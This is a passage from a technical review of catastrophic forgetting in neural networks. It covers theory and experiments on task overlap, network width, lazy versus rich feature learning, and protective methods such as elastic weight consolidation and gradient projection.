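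Training time matters because of the hinge loss. While y × output is below 1, the slope of the loss is constant, so every example contributes equally at every step and T steps have exactly T times the effect of one. The first section's first-order rule for how a step on B changes the loss on A then holds throughout training. If training continues after some examples reach the flat part of the loss, those examples stop contributing while others continue, and the formula for S_j fails. Longer training also increases every term of the bounds. But training cannot be much shorter either, because a task's own contribution to the output is only about hT/(2d²), so h × T has to be about d².

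The same calculation shows that penalizing movement away from the previous task's weights brings no real improvement in this regime, because, as Taheri and colleagues prove, the penalty has the same effect as a smaller step size. For instance, if the penalty's strength times h is 0.01, 200 steps with the penalty move the weights as far as 87 steps without it. The network forgets less, but it also learns less of the new task.

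### Simulations

The simulations show the same trends as the bounds, at far smaller widths. In a network with 1,000 hidden units and three tasks in 50 dimensions, forgetting almost disappeared when Taheri and colleagues raised the number of examples per task from 2,500 to 5,000. In another test, they kept the first task's dataset fixed and gave each later task 500, 2,000 or 6,000 examples. The conference slides show that the network forgot less of the first task as the later datasets grew.

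Increasing the width helped up to about 1,000 units, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference, as expected, since two of the three terms do not depend on width. In a series of six tasks, doubling the training time from 2,000 to 4,000 steps lowered the loss on the first task just after the network had learned it, but raised it after the network had trained on later tasks.

Images of digits do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because different digits share many pixels. Even so, when a network learned to tell 0 from 1 using 50 examples and then learned to tell 2 from 3, it generally forgot less about 0 and 1 if it was trained on more examples of 2 and 3. This pattern did not hold in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. In the larger of two versions, more data for the second task reduced forgetting up to about 250 examples and increased it after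 that.

### Fine-tuning that overwrites a feature

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a network whose hidden units do change direction. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weaker model's outputs and getting a model that outperforms the weaker one. For comparison, Awano and Suzuki also prove what happens when the same strong model learns from correct labels, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

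The model scores inputs, as a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. The true score is a sum of functions, one per task, and each function depends on the input only through its inner product with a single direction, the task's feature. Each task has its own group of hidden units. In the case of interest, the old task's units already point along the old feature. The new task's units point in random directions within an s-dimensional subspace that contains the new feature, as if pretraining had narrowed down the feature's direction without determining it exactly.

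Each fine-tuning step uses a fresh random input, with a label from the new task only. The step moves every hidden unit, including the old task's, along the gradient of a loss that decreases as the output and label agree more, and then rescales each unit's weights to length 1. The output weights stay fixed.

Let z be the cosine of the angle between a unit's weights and the new feature. The theorem assumes that the new task's function is uncorrelated with its input and with the square of its input, as u⁴ − 6u² + 3 is for normally distributed u. A unit that is nearly perpendicular to the feature then gets almost no signal. In expectation, each step changes z by an amount proportional to

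z^(p − 1) × (1 − z²)

where p is the lowest power of the input with which the function correlates. In the example p is 4, so the pull grows with the cube of z.

This favours units that already point slightly towards the new feature. The time a unit needs to reach that feature is roughly proportional to 1/z^(p − 2), with z at its starting value. The new task's own units start at z ≈ 1/√s, while the old units start at the cosine between the old and new features. The old units therefore reach the new feature first if the two features are similar enough, meaning that their cosine exceeds 1/√s by a factor that depends on the sizes of the groups and the functions involved.

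Forgetting occurs because each gradient step on the new task also moves the units that learned the old one, and since the new labels contain nothing about the old task, no part of the gradient moves them back. Awano and Suzuki prove that by the time any of the new task's units has aligned with the new feature, the affected old units have too. If the two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the alignment of those old units with the old feature falls from about 1 to about 0.3. The theorem covers only old units whose response has the right combination of signs, which is a constant fraction of the group under random initialisation. A lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, since the network has a separate group of units for the new feature.

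The simulation uses s = 128, p = 4 and features with a cosine of 0.3. The new units start at about 0.09, so the old units' head start makes them about 11 times faster. But each unit's gradient shrinks in proportion to the size of its group, and there are 512 old units and only 64 new ones, which cuts the advantage to about 1.4. After 20 million steps, the old units had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the new feature, while the new units had not yet converged. The process was still incomplete, because a unit that turns directly from the old feature to the new one can still have a cosine of about 0.81 with the old feature when its alignment with the new one is 0.8.

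Awano and Suzuki also acknowledge limits to the theorem. It describes the direction of the hidden units, not the accuracy of the final scores, and they do not analyse training of the output weights. It applies only to this training procedure, and they expect that a method that explicitly protects old weights could avoid the loss.

In the same network, weak-to-strong training preserves the old features. Almost all inputs now come from the new task's subspace, and the label is a non-linear transformation of the weak model's output. This label does correlate with the square of the input, so the pull on a unit is proportional to z. The alignment therefore grows exponentially, and a head start saves much less time. If the group of old units is large enough, or its task has a small enough weight in the total score, the old units move slowly and training ends before they have turned far. The proof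 also requires the new task's function to be symmetric around zero. In the simulation, the new units reached an alignment of about 0.95 in 10,000 steps, while the old units' alignment with their own feature stayed at about 1.0. This training uses no labels from the old task either.

### Overlap, with and without feature learning

Both theorems depend on how much the tasks overlap, but the same overlap has very different effects in the two settings. In the four-cloud example, an overlap of 0.3 raised the loss on one cloud by 0.09, because in lazy training the harm is proportional to the square of the overlap and to the training time. In Awano and Suzuki's network, an overlap of 0.3 can eventually turn a unit completely toward the new feature, because a unit that has turned a little is pulled more strongly at the next step. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and losses differ.

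Whether a non-linear network trained by gradient descent forgets an earlier task therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap, how far the hidden units move, how long training lasts, and which inputs and labels the new task supplies.

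## Does making a network wider reduce forgetting?

The theorem in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* applies only to enormously wide networks. Researchers can also test the effect of width directly by adding units to each layer of an ordinary network and measuring how much it forgets. If spare parameters were enough to prevent forgetting, a wider network should forget less because it has more of them. Between 2020 and 2024, four groups ran this test and reached different conclusions.

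### Four tests of width

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset into two tasks of five classes. They trained three common types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on one task and then the other, with a separate output layer for each. Each task lasted 30 epochs, or passes through the data, which was enough for the networks to fit every training image. The widest networks, which had about ten times as many parameters as the narrowest, were more accurate on each task but lost almost the same percentage of their accuracy on the first task.

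Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that making networks wider greatly reduced forgetting. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to recognise handwritten digits rotated by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, one angle at a time. In the other, a ten-layer WideResNet, a type of image network that comes in several widths, learned the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five classes each. The networks trained on each task for five epochs.

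| Network | Width | Accuracy just after each task | Average forgetting (points) | Final accuracy on all tasks | Accuracy from mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, rotated digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 | 65.9% | 91.2% |
| Two-layer, rotated digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 | 75.2% | 94.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | normal | 81.1% | 37.3 | 47.1% | 81.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 8 times normal | 87.5% | 29.4 | 59.7% | 84.8% |

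The wider networks forgot less and learned each new task better. On the rotated digits, wide networks with no stored data matched or outperformed the 32-unit network when it replayed from a store of 125 or 250 examples.

Extra depth did not help. On CIFAR-100, a ten-layer network with 3.7 million parameters lost 29.4 points, while a 28-layer network with 3.6 million lost 36.2. So the number of parameters alone does not determine how much a network forgets.

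Mirzadeh and colleagues offered three explanations for the effect of width, and their measurements fit all of them:

- The gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks. By the first section's rule, this reduces the harm that a step on one task does to another.
- More entries of the gradient were close to zero, so a new task changed fewer weights.
- The weights moved a shorter distance relative to their size, as they do in lazy training.

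The third explanation leads to a limit on the damage:

rise in the old task's loss ≤ D × (steepest slope of that loss within distance D)

where D is how far the weights move while the network learns the new task. Depth may have the opposite effect because it enlarges the gradients. During training on the fifth task, the gradient in the first layer of an eight-layer network was almost three times as large as in a two-layer one.

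They also proved that two models can represent exactly the same functions and still forget differently. The network a × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which has one hidden unit and no non-linearity, can represent the same functions as the first section's model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. That model learned task A (input (1, 0), answer 1) and then task B (input (0, 1), answer 2) without forgetting. Suppose the new network finishes task A with a = 1 and weights (1, 0). Training on B in small steps then raises both a and w₂ until a × w₂ = 2, at about a = 1.60 and w₂ = 1.25. Because both tasks use a, the output on A's example rises from 1 to 1.60.

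The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the starting point. If the network finishes A with a = 10 and the weights (0.1, 0), its output on A is again 1. But B now needs only a small change in w₂, to about 0.2, and a rises only from 10 to 10.002. The output on A ends at 1.0002, so this second network, which is in lazy training, forgets almost nothing.

### Training for longer

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks of practical size are wide enough for lazy training to protect them from forgetting. They trained ten-layer WideResNets on series of tasks made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 classes. They trained for five epochs per task in one version of the experiment and 50 in the other.

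With five epochs per task, forgetting fell as width increased. With 50 epochs, the networks learned each task to high accuracy, and width no longer reduced forgetting. The weights moved a long way at every width, so these networks were not in lazy training. Only a two-layer network on rotated digits behaved as the theory predicted, forgetting less and moving its weights less as width increased, but those widths were far larger than the ones used in practice.

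Wenger and colleagues think width appeared to reduce forgetting at five epochs mainly because their wide networks reached lower accuracy on each task and so had less accuracy to lose. This does not explain the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wide networks learned each task better. In their WideResNets, average forgetting divided by the accuracy just after each task, a rough measure of relative loss, fell from 46% to 34% as width increased. One difference between the studies is that Mirzadeh and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each network, while Wenger and colleagues list a single learning rate for all their WideResNets. But Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for only five epochs per task, so they have no result to compare with Wenger and colleagues' result at 50 epochs.

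*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, a 2026 study of electrical networks that learn by adjusting their resistances, also found that training time explained an apparent effect of size. When size and training time were varied separately, size had only a weak effect on forgetting, while longer training on the second task caused much more forgetting. Some of the networks that forgot little had not fully learned the second task.

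### Up to 65,536 units

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tested networks with up to 65,536 hidden units, 32 times the earlier maximum of 2,048. They also proved a limit on how far a network's outputs on an old task can shift during later training. For a network of width W, the limit is proportional to

(number of later tasks) × W^(−β)

where β is a positive number that depends on the data. The proof assumes that the weights in each layer move, relative to their size, by at most a constant times W^(−β) during each new task. Guha and Lakshman measured the movement and found that β was about 0.31 for rotated digits and 0.12 for rotated pictures of clothing. To halve the limit, one would need a network about nine times as wide for the digits and about 320 times as wide for the clothing.

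This supports the idea of diminishing returns but does not quite prove it. The theorem gives an upper limit, so the real shift could fall faster than the limit. Guha and Lakshman also acknowledge that they have not proved their assumption about how far the weights move.

Their experiments are mixed too. With one hidden layer and five epochs per task, average forgetting in points was:

| Width | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing |
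|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 1,024 | 32.6 | 45.3 |
| 32,768 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 44.6 |

On the digits, going from 32 to 1,024 units cut forgetting by 5.1 points, and going from 1,024 to 32,768 cut it by another 6.0. Each doubling of the width helped about as much as the one before, except the last, which didn't help. The gain per added unit shrank, though, because the second step added 32 times as many units as the first. On the clothing images, width hardly mattered. On photographs of house numbers, it had little effect in networks with one hidden layer and increased forgetting in networks with two or three.

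Making a model larger may increase forgetting at some sizes and reduce it at others. In a regression problem in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), forgetting increased with model size until the number of parameters roughly matched the complexity of the task, then fell in much larger models. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) also proves that, under a condition on the two tasks, adding trainable parameters past a certain number has diminishing returns.

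### Two ways to widen a network

Graldi and colleagues suggested in 2025 that these studies reached different results because widening a network usually also makes its training lazier. They separated the two effects by changing how the network's output depends on its width.

Suppose the last step of the network divides the output by a number γ. If γ is large, the hidden units have to change a lot to change the output, so training is rich, while a small γ makes tiny changes enough, so training is lazy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, describes the same effect in networks of ordinary size. Graldi and colleagues also multiply the learning rate by γ² so the output still changes at a similar speed.

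In a network with N units per layer, the activity of a hidden unit changes during training by an amount proportional to

γ / √N

There are then two natural ways to choose γ as the network grows:

- In the neural tangent parameterisation, γ is always 1. The features move less as the network gets wider, and in the limit of infinite width they do not move at all. According to Graldi and colleagues, the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, are equivalent to this.
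- In the maximal update parameterisation, γ = γ₀ × √N, where γ₀ is a number that the researcher chooses. The ratio γ / √N is then γ₀ at any width, so the features move by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks.

The researchers matched the two versions at 64 units. When the network grows to 4,096 units, the features move about an eighth as much as they did at 64 in the first version and the same amount in the second. At the same width, both versions have the same number of parameters and can represent the same functions. In the second version, adjusting γ₀ also moves training from lazy, near 0, to rich, at 1.

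### How a new task changes the old loss

The reason this matters for forgetting is clearest in an equation that Graldi and colleagues derive for two tasks. Take the loss on each example to be half the squared error, and let the steps be very small. While the network trains on task B,

rate of change of the loss on A = − sum of e_A × K × e_B

The sum runs over every pair of one example from A and one from B. The errors e_A and e_B are the right answers minus the network's outputs. The cross-task kernel K is the inner product of the gradient of the output on A's input and the gradient of the output on B's input, both with respect to the weights.

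Each factor has a simple meaning:

- e_B is how much the network still has to learn about the new example. Once it reaches zero for every new example, the old loss stops changing.
- K is how strongly a change that raises the output on the new input also raises it on the old one. If K is zero, the new example has no effect on the old one at that moment.
- e_A is how wrong the network already is on the old example. It starts near zero if the network learned A well, so forgetting starts slowly. If e_A and K × e_B have the same sign, training on B improves the old answer.

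This is the first section's rule for the effect of a step on B, with each gradient split into an error and a gradient of the output. It holds at any width and for any amount of feature learning. In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the features stay fixed after the first task and only the output layer changes. They based this version on their finding that the layers nearest the output cause most of the forgetting. Resetting those layers to their earlier values after training on the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first.

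For a network with one hidden layer, and leaving out constant factors,

K = (similarity of hidden activities) + (similarity of backward signals) × (similarity of inputs)

The first term is the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … from French's explanation of the 1989 experiments, divided by the number of hidden units. A backward signal is how strongly the output responds to each hidden unit. In deeper networks, each layer adds a similar product.

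In lazy training, K is fixed from the start. In rich training, feature learning changes K as the network learns B, and can create an overlap between the tasks that was absent when training on B began. In the earlier example with output a × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), the two tasks' inputs are perpendicular, so the second term is zero and K is w₁ × w₂. When training on B begins, w₂ is 0, so K is also 0 and the tasks do not interfere. As the network learns B, w₂ and K both grow to 1.25 in the version that starts with a = 1. In the version that starts with a = 10, K never exceeds 0.02.

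Graldi and colleagues also worked out what happens to this equation in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In that limit, each hidden unit behaves like an independent draw from the same probability distribution, so a computer can simulate the distribution instead of the units. The term that describes how the features move is multiplied by γ₀, so it vanishes when γ₀ is 0. The researchers compared the simulation with real networks on two tasks made from 30 images of digits, with the pixels shuffled in the second task. As the real networks grew wider, their forgetting approached the simulated value. The test had to be tiny because the computation needed for the simulation grows with the cube of the number of examples and of the number of tasks.

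### Width helps when it makes training lazier

Graldi and colleagues ran their main experiments with a small residual network on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, with a separate output layer for each task. In the neural tangent version, wider networks forgot less. In the maximal update version with γ₀ = 1, width did not reduce forgetting, and the results for the wider networks were nearly identical.

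This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. Networks with default settings become lazier as they widen, which can explain why Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a benefit after five epochs per task. Longer training lets the features change more, which cancels the benefit, as Wenger and colleagues found. When Graldi and colleagues varied the training time, longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and weakened the effect of width. The 30 epochs that Ramasesh and colleagues used also fit this explanation, although Graldi and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

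More layers mean more feature learning in both parameterisations, which would also explain why depth did not help Mirzadeh and colleagues. Graldi and colleagues tried a version that also scales down each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. Forgetting then stayed about the same at every depth they tested, though they regard these results as preliminary.

### A threshold in the amount of feature learning

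Graldi and colleagues varied γ₀ between lazy and rich training to see how forgetting depends on feature learning. After the network learned each task, they recorded its hidden activities on that task's images, then measured how much these activities changed as it learned later tasks.

At low γ₀, the features hardly changed and forgetting was low. Above a threshold value of γ₀, feature change and forgetting both increased sharply. Across all widths and values of γ₀, networks whose features changed more also forgot more. Wider networks forgot less only below the threshold. In the small experiment with digits, they forgot more above it.

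The rise may be sharp partly because of the learning rate, which grows with the square of γ₀ in these experiments. Atanasov and colleagues found that this growth suits lazy training but is too fast for rich training. Graldi and colleagues raise this possibility themselves but do not test it, so it is not yet clear how abrupt the threshold would be with a better learning rate, or at what value of γ₀ it would appear.

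γ₀ = 1 was best when the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, but γ₀ ≈ 0.1 gave the best final accuracy when it learned the tasks one after another. At much lower values, the network forgot little but learned each task poorly. Raising γ₀ to about 0.1 improved learning considerably and hardly increased forgetting. Above that, forgetting rose quickly, learning improved only a little, and a wider network did no better than a narrow one.

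The best value was about 0.1 on both the split photographs and the shuffled digits at every width. In the version that adjusts for depth, it also stayed the same as the network got deeper. One could therefore find the best setting on a small network and use it on a large one, which takes much less computation than searching on the large network.

### Similar tasks and a broad first task

The best amount of feature learning depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues made a series of tasks from the digits by shuffling only some of the pixels, and they made the tasks more similar by shuffling fewer. When the tasks were more similar, the features changed less at any given γ₀, the threshold moved to a higher γ₀, and the best γ₀ moved closer to 1. This makes sense, since training on identical tasks amounts to ordinary training on a single dataset, where γ₀ = 1 is best.

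Ramasesh and colleagues blended images of a second task with images of the first, and found that the network forgot most when the tasks were moderately similar. It forgot less when the tasks were very different because they had trained it to represent other kinds of images differently, so its features for the two tasks overlapped little. It also forgot less when the tasks were nearly identical, because the new answers agreed with the old ones. In linear regression, forgetting after a single round of two tasks was also greatest at moderate similarity.

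Graldi and colleagues also split TinyImageNet into tasks with 2, 10 or 40 classes each. With 2 classes per task, the results resembled those for CIFAR-10. With 40, forgetting first rose with γ₀ and then fell. The features changed a lot during the first task but much less during later ones. They call this the pretraining effect, because the first task seems to teach features that later tasks can reuse. After the first task, the network is effectively in lazy training even though γ₀ is high. In this case, γ₀ = 1 gave the best final accuracy, and greater width also reduced forgetting.

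This fits McRae and Hetherington's 1993 finding about broad early training, as well as research on scale in pretrained models. But tasks with more classes also have more images, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of variety in the first task from the effect of more data.

### Tests in 2026

The 2026 papers on this explanation test parts of it in other settings, and none repeats the experiments of Graldi and colleagues. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studies the fine-tuning of language models. As pretraining progressed, SmolLM became more prone to forgetting in later fine-tuning and to changes in its features. Both tendencies increased when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. This supports the link between changing features and forgetting in a very different kind of network, but it doesn't show whether the feature changes cause the forgetting.

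*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) compares training on old and new data together with training on new data alone, using deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linearities. Making the networks wider did not make the two approaches equivalent, and lazy and rich networks gave different results. In lazy training, joint training sped up learning by reusing past data, but it hurt when the new task had drifted too far from the average of the old ones. Rich networks were less constrained by this drift. The experiments measure how much old data helps with a new task, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. They do suggest that feature learning can be an advantage when the data change, which is a reason not to make training as lazy as possible.

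### Do spare parameters prevent forgetting?

Adding parameters makes a joint solution more likely to exist, but one already existed in almost every network in the width experiments, including the narrowest. Guha and Lakshman's network with 32 hidden units reached 91.8% accuracy on the five rotated-digit tasks when trained on all of them together, and 56.3% when trained on them one after another. A network with 65,536 units, 2,048 times as wide, reached 96.2% and 69.6%, so training on the tasks in sequence still ended about 27 points below training on them together.

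A network has the same parameters and can represent the same functions under both parameterisations, but widening it reduces forgetting only under the one that makes training lazier as width grows. Width therefore seems to reduce forgetting by limiting how far the features move. Having more possible solutions does not help by itself, because plain gradient descent on B does not favour solutions that also fit A. Other researchers have proved that extra parameters reduce forgetting in some linear regression problems, but those models have fixed features.

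Graldi and colleagues also measured the curvature of the joint loss, which is the loss on all the tasks so far, at the weights the network reached. For γ₀ above about 0.2, the average curvature was negative, especially in wide networks. Average curvature cannot be negative at a local minimum, so training had not ended at a local minimum of the joint loss. They consider these measurements preliminary because it is difficult to compare the curvature of networks of different sizes.

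Graldi and colleagues conclude that neither width nor the choice of γ₀ removes the trade-off between forgetting little and learning each task well. Setting γ₀ to 0.1 is a good compromise for their benchmarks, but these were small sets of images with at most 20 tasks, and other data may need a different value.

Size alone therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting. It helps when the network is close to lazy training, or when it has already learned features that the new tasks can use. A larger network also takes more memory and computation, and Mirzadeh and colleagues caution against widening a network just to reduce forgetting. Wenger and colleagues recommend limiting how much the weights change during a new task, or allowing only changes that hardly affect the network's answers on old tasks.

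## Penalties and projections that protect old tasks

Two families of methods follow Wenger and colleagues' advice and still use gradient descent. One adds a penalty to the loss on the new task, and the other removes part of each step. Both store information about the old task.

### Sharp and flat directions

Once training on task A has converged, the damage from later training depends on the curvature of A's loss, as in the first section. If the weights change by d,

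rise in the loss on A ≈ ½ × d · (H d)

H is the Hessian of A's loss, a table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes.

Take two weights that have moved by x and y from A's solution, and suppose that A's loss has risen by

25 × (x + y)² + 0.25 × (x − y)²

The changes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are equally long, but the first raises the loss by 1 and the second by only 0.01, because the loss curves 100 times more sharply in the first direction.

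In a trained network, the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. If a network had a million weights, with a curvature of 10 in 100 directions and zero in all the others, a change of length 1 in a random direction would raise the loss by 0.0005 on average, while a change entirely within the sharp directions would raise it by 5. If updates for an unrelated task behaved like random ones, they would lie almost entirely outside the sharp directions, and forgetting would be negligible.

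The rule assumes that training on A ended at a minimum. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that this is roughly true. On three image benchmarks, the loss curved downwards in some directions, but only 5% to 7% as strongly as it curved upwards in the sharpest direction. The size of H is a bigger obstacle, since H has a trillion entries for a model with a million weights.

### Elastic weight consolidation

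Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, keep only the diagonal of this table, one number per weight. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on task B with the loss

loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring with stiffness λFᵢ, where λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared derivative, with respect to weight i, of the log-probability the network assigns to an answer. Near a minimum, Fᵢ equals the second derivative of the loss, but computing it takes only first derivatives. The penalty is therefore λ times the second-order rule without the terms that link different weights.

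The formula also has a Bayesian reading. By Bayes' rule,

log p(w given A and B) = log p(B given w) + log p(w given A) + a constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B. The second contains all the information about the weights that comes from task A, so a learner that stored this distribution exactly would not need A's data. For a neural network, the distribution is too complicated to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on A's solution, with a separate width for each weight.

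In the two-weight example, EWC forgets more of task A than necessary because it uses only the diagonal of H. Suppose task B needs x = 0.1 and does not depend on y. The solution that harms A least lowers y to about −0.098, which keeps x + y close to zero and raises A's loss by 0.01. The diagonal entries of H are 50.5 for both weights, and EWC has no term that connects them, so y stays at 0 and A's loss rises by 0.25. Sutton's separate step sizes fail on combinations of weights for the same reason.

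Some recent methods keep more of the table. The K-FAC approximation describes the curvature of each layer with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices hold about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to keep edits to a language model within flat directions. *CGaLore* (2026), a method for speech recognition models, is based on multiplying the new task's gradient by the inverse of H. In the example, this multiplication turns a push of (1, 0) into (0.505, −0.495), which lowers y almost as fast as it raises x.

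### What EWC achieved

Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that an overparameterised network probably has a solution for task B close to its solution for task A, so EWC's penalty on changing weights need not prevent it from learning B. They tested this on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. Plain SGD forgot the first task. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. EWC retained the first task and learned the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, also found that EWC forgot much less than plain training, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

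Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn. It could score at most 10, one point for each game played at human level or better. Plain gradient descent stayed below 1. With EWC the network learned several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. A few parameters and a short-term memory specific to each game also protected against forgetting, as did returning to the games several times.

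One of their tests examined the diagonal approximation directly by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on the weights that EWC rates as unimportant did less damage than uniform noise, so the ratings are informative. But noise restricted to weights rated as having no effect did as much damage as the noise spread over the other low-rated weights, when it should have done none. EWC therefore fails to protect some weights that the old task needs.

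### Orthogonal gradient descent

Projection methods change the step instead of the loss. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. After training on task A, take a sample of its examples. For each one, compute the gradient of the network's output for the correct class with respect to all the weights.
2. From each of these gradients, subtract the parts that lie along those already stored, so that the stored directions v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular to one another.
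3. While training on B, replace each gradient g by g minus its component along every stored direction.
4. After training on B, add directions for B's examples in the same way.

Some projection methods store gradients of the network's output because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on examples that the network already fits. A small enough projected step still cannot raise the loss on the new task, B, because the projected gradient never has a negative dot product with the original one.

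In a linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, so it never changes and the protection is exact. The earlier example where separate step sizes failed shows this. Task A was the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, which left the weights at (0.5, 0.5), and task B was the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. B's gradient is a multiple of (1, 0). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves a multiple of (0.5, −0.5), and moving in that direction takes the weights to (1, 0), which solves both tasks.

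In a deep network, the output gradients change as the weights change, and A's data are no longer available to recompute them. For example, the earlier network a × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) finished task A with a = 1 and weights (1, 0), and plain training on B then raised its output on A's example from 1 to 1.60. With the projection, a rises to 1.41 and w₁ falls to 0.59, so the output on A's example ends at 0.83. The squared error is 0.03, compared with 0.36 after plain training.

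Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that orthogonal gradient descent does not forget in the lazy limit, where the output gradients stay fixed. Farajtabar and colleagues found that, in practice, the method performed worse with large learning rates because they move the weights away from the point where the stored gradients are accurate.

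Storage is another difficulty because each stored gradient is as large as the network. In the digit experiments the network had about 90,000 parameters, so 200 gradients contain about 18 million numbers, while the 200 images they come from have 157,000 pixels. *FOGO* (2026) notes that the stored set grows with every task, which makes the method impractical for large models. Doan, Abbana Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, compress the set by keeping only its main directions.

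### Gradient projection memory

The method in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) stores much less by working one layer at a time. As in linear regression, every update to a layer's weights lies in the span of the layer's inputs. If an update is perpendicular to all the inputs the layer receives on the old task, the layer's output on that task doesn't change.

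After each task, the method passes a sample of the data through the network and records the inputs to every layer. A singular value decomposition then finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs they account for. The method stores the fewest directions that cover a chosen share of the inputs, such as 95%. During the next task, it removes the part of each layer's update that lies along the stored directions. Afterwards, it adds only the new task's directions that the stored ones do not already cover.

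If every input direction were stored, this protection would be exact even in a deep non-linear network. When the first layer's output stays the same on the old data, so does the second layer's input, and so on up to the last layer. But the inputs usually have at least a small component in almost every direction, so storing every direction would leave no room to learn. The threshold makes the protection approximate, and lowering it leaves more freedom for the new task but causes more forgetting.

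Farajtabar et al. and Saha et al. tested projection methods on digits with shuffled pixels, in networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The table gives the average accuracy on all tasks at the end of training. A-GEM stores old examples and uses their loss gradients to correct each step.

| Method | Farajtabar and colleagues, 5 tasks | Saha and colleagues, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 79.6% | not tested |
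| EWC | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| A-GEM | 89.4% | 83.6% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 88.4% | 82.6% |
| Gradient projection memory | not tested | 93.9% |
| Mixed training | 91.1% | 96.7% |

EWC does barely better than plain SGD in one column and much better than orthogonal gradient descent in the other. The training settings probably explain much of this, so a ranking from a single paper is not very reliable. Gradient projection memory used about 1/400 as much memory as orthogonal gradient descent.

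On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, gradient projection memory had no forgetting and reached 72.5% accuracy, against 79.6% for mixed training. Each task had its own output layer in that test, so the network was given the task label. When the network had to tell all the classes apart without the task label, a method that replays data did better.

### Updates do not miss the sharp directions

This protection would be unnecessary if updates for a new task were like random ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that they are not, in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained three types of image network on one group of CIFAR-100 classes, computed the curvature of the loss, and then began plain training on a second group. Nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, fell on the sharpest 0.06% of directions, more than 150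 times the share expected of a random update.

To express the effect as a single number, they compare the damage with that of a random change of the same length:

rise in the loss on A ≈ ½ × α × |d|² × (average curvature over all directions)

A random change has α = 1. In the two-weight example, the average curvature is 50.5, so the change (0.1, 0.1) has α ≈ 2 and the change (0.1, −0.1) has α ≈ 0.02. In the real networks, α was around 1,000 and stayed high over the 80 measured steps. The second-order rule predicted the rise in the old loss well at first, but the actual rise later exceeded the prediction. The first-order rule predicted little of the rise, and random changes of the same length barely raised the old loss.

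Peng, Zhang and colleagues call this adversarial alignment, after adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the small change that harms a network most. Gradient descent does not search for such a change, so the alignment needs another explanation. Similar data cannot fully explain it, because the alignment also appeared when the second task was judging the sentiment of sentences, and when it consisted of digits after a random rotation of all the pixel values.

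Their explanation is that the old weights shape both the new gradients and the old curvature. Training with weight decay tends to leave each weight matrix with low rank, so it passes on signals strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The gradient for one layer passes through the other layers' matrices, which confine it to the few directions they pass on. A change in that layer affects the old outputs through the same matrices, so the old loss is sharp in those directions too.

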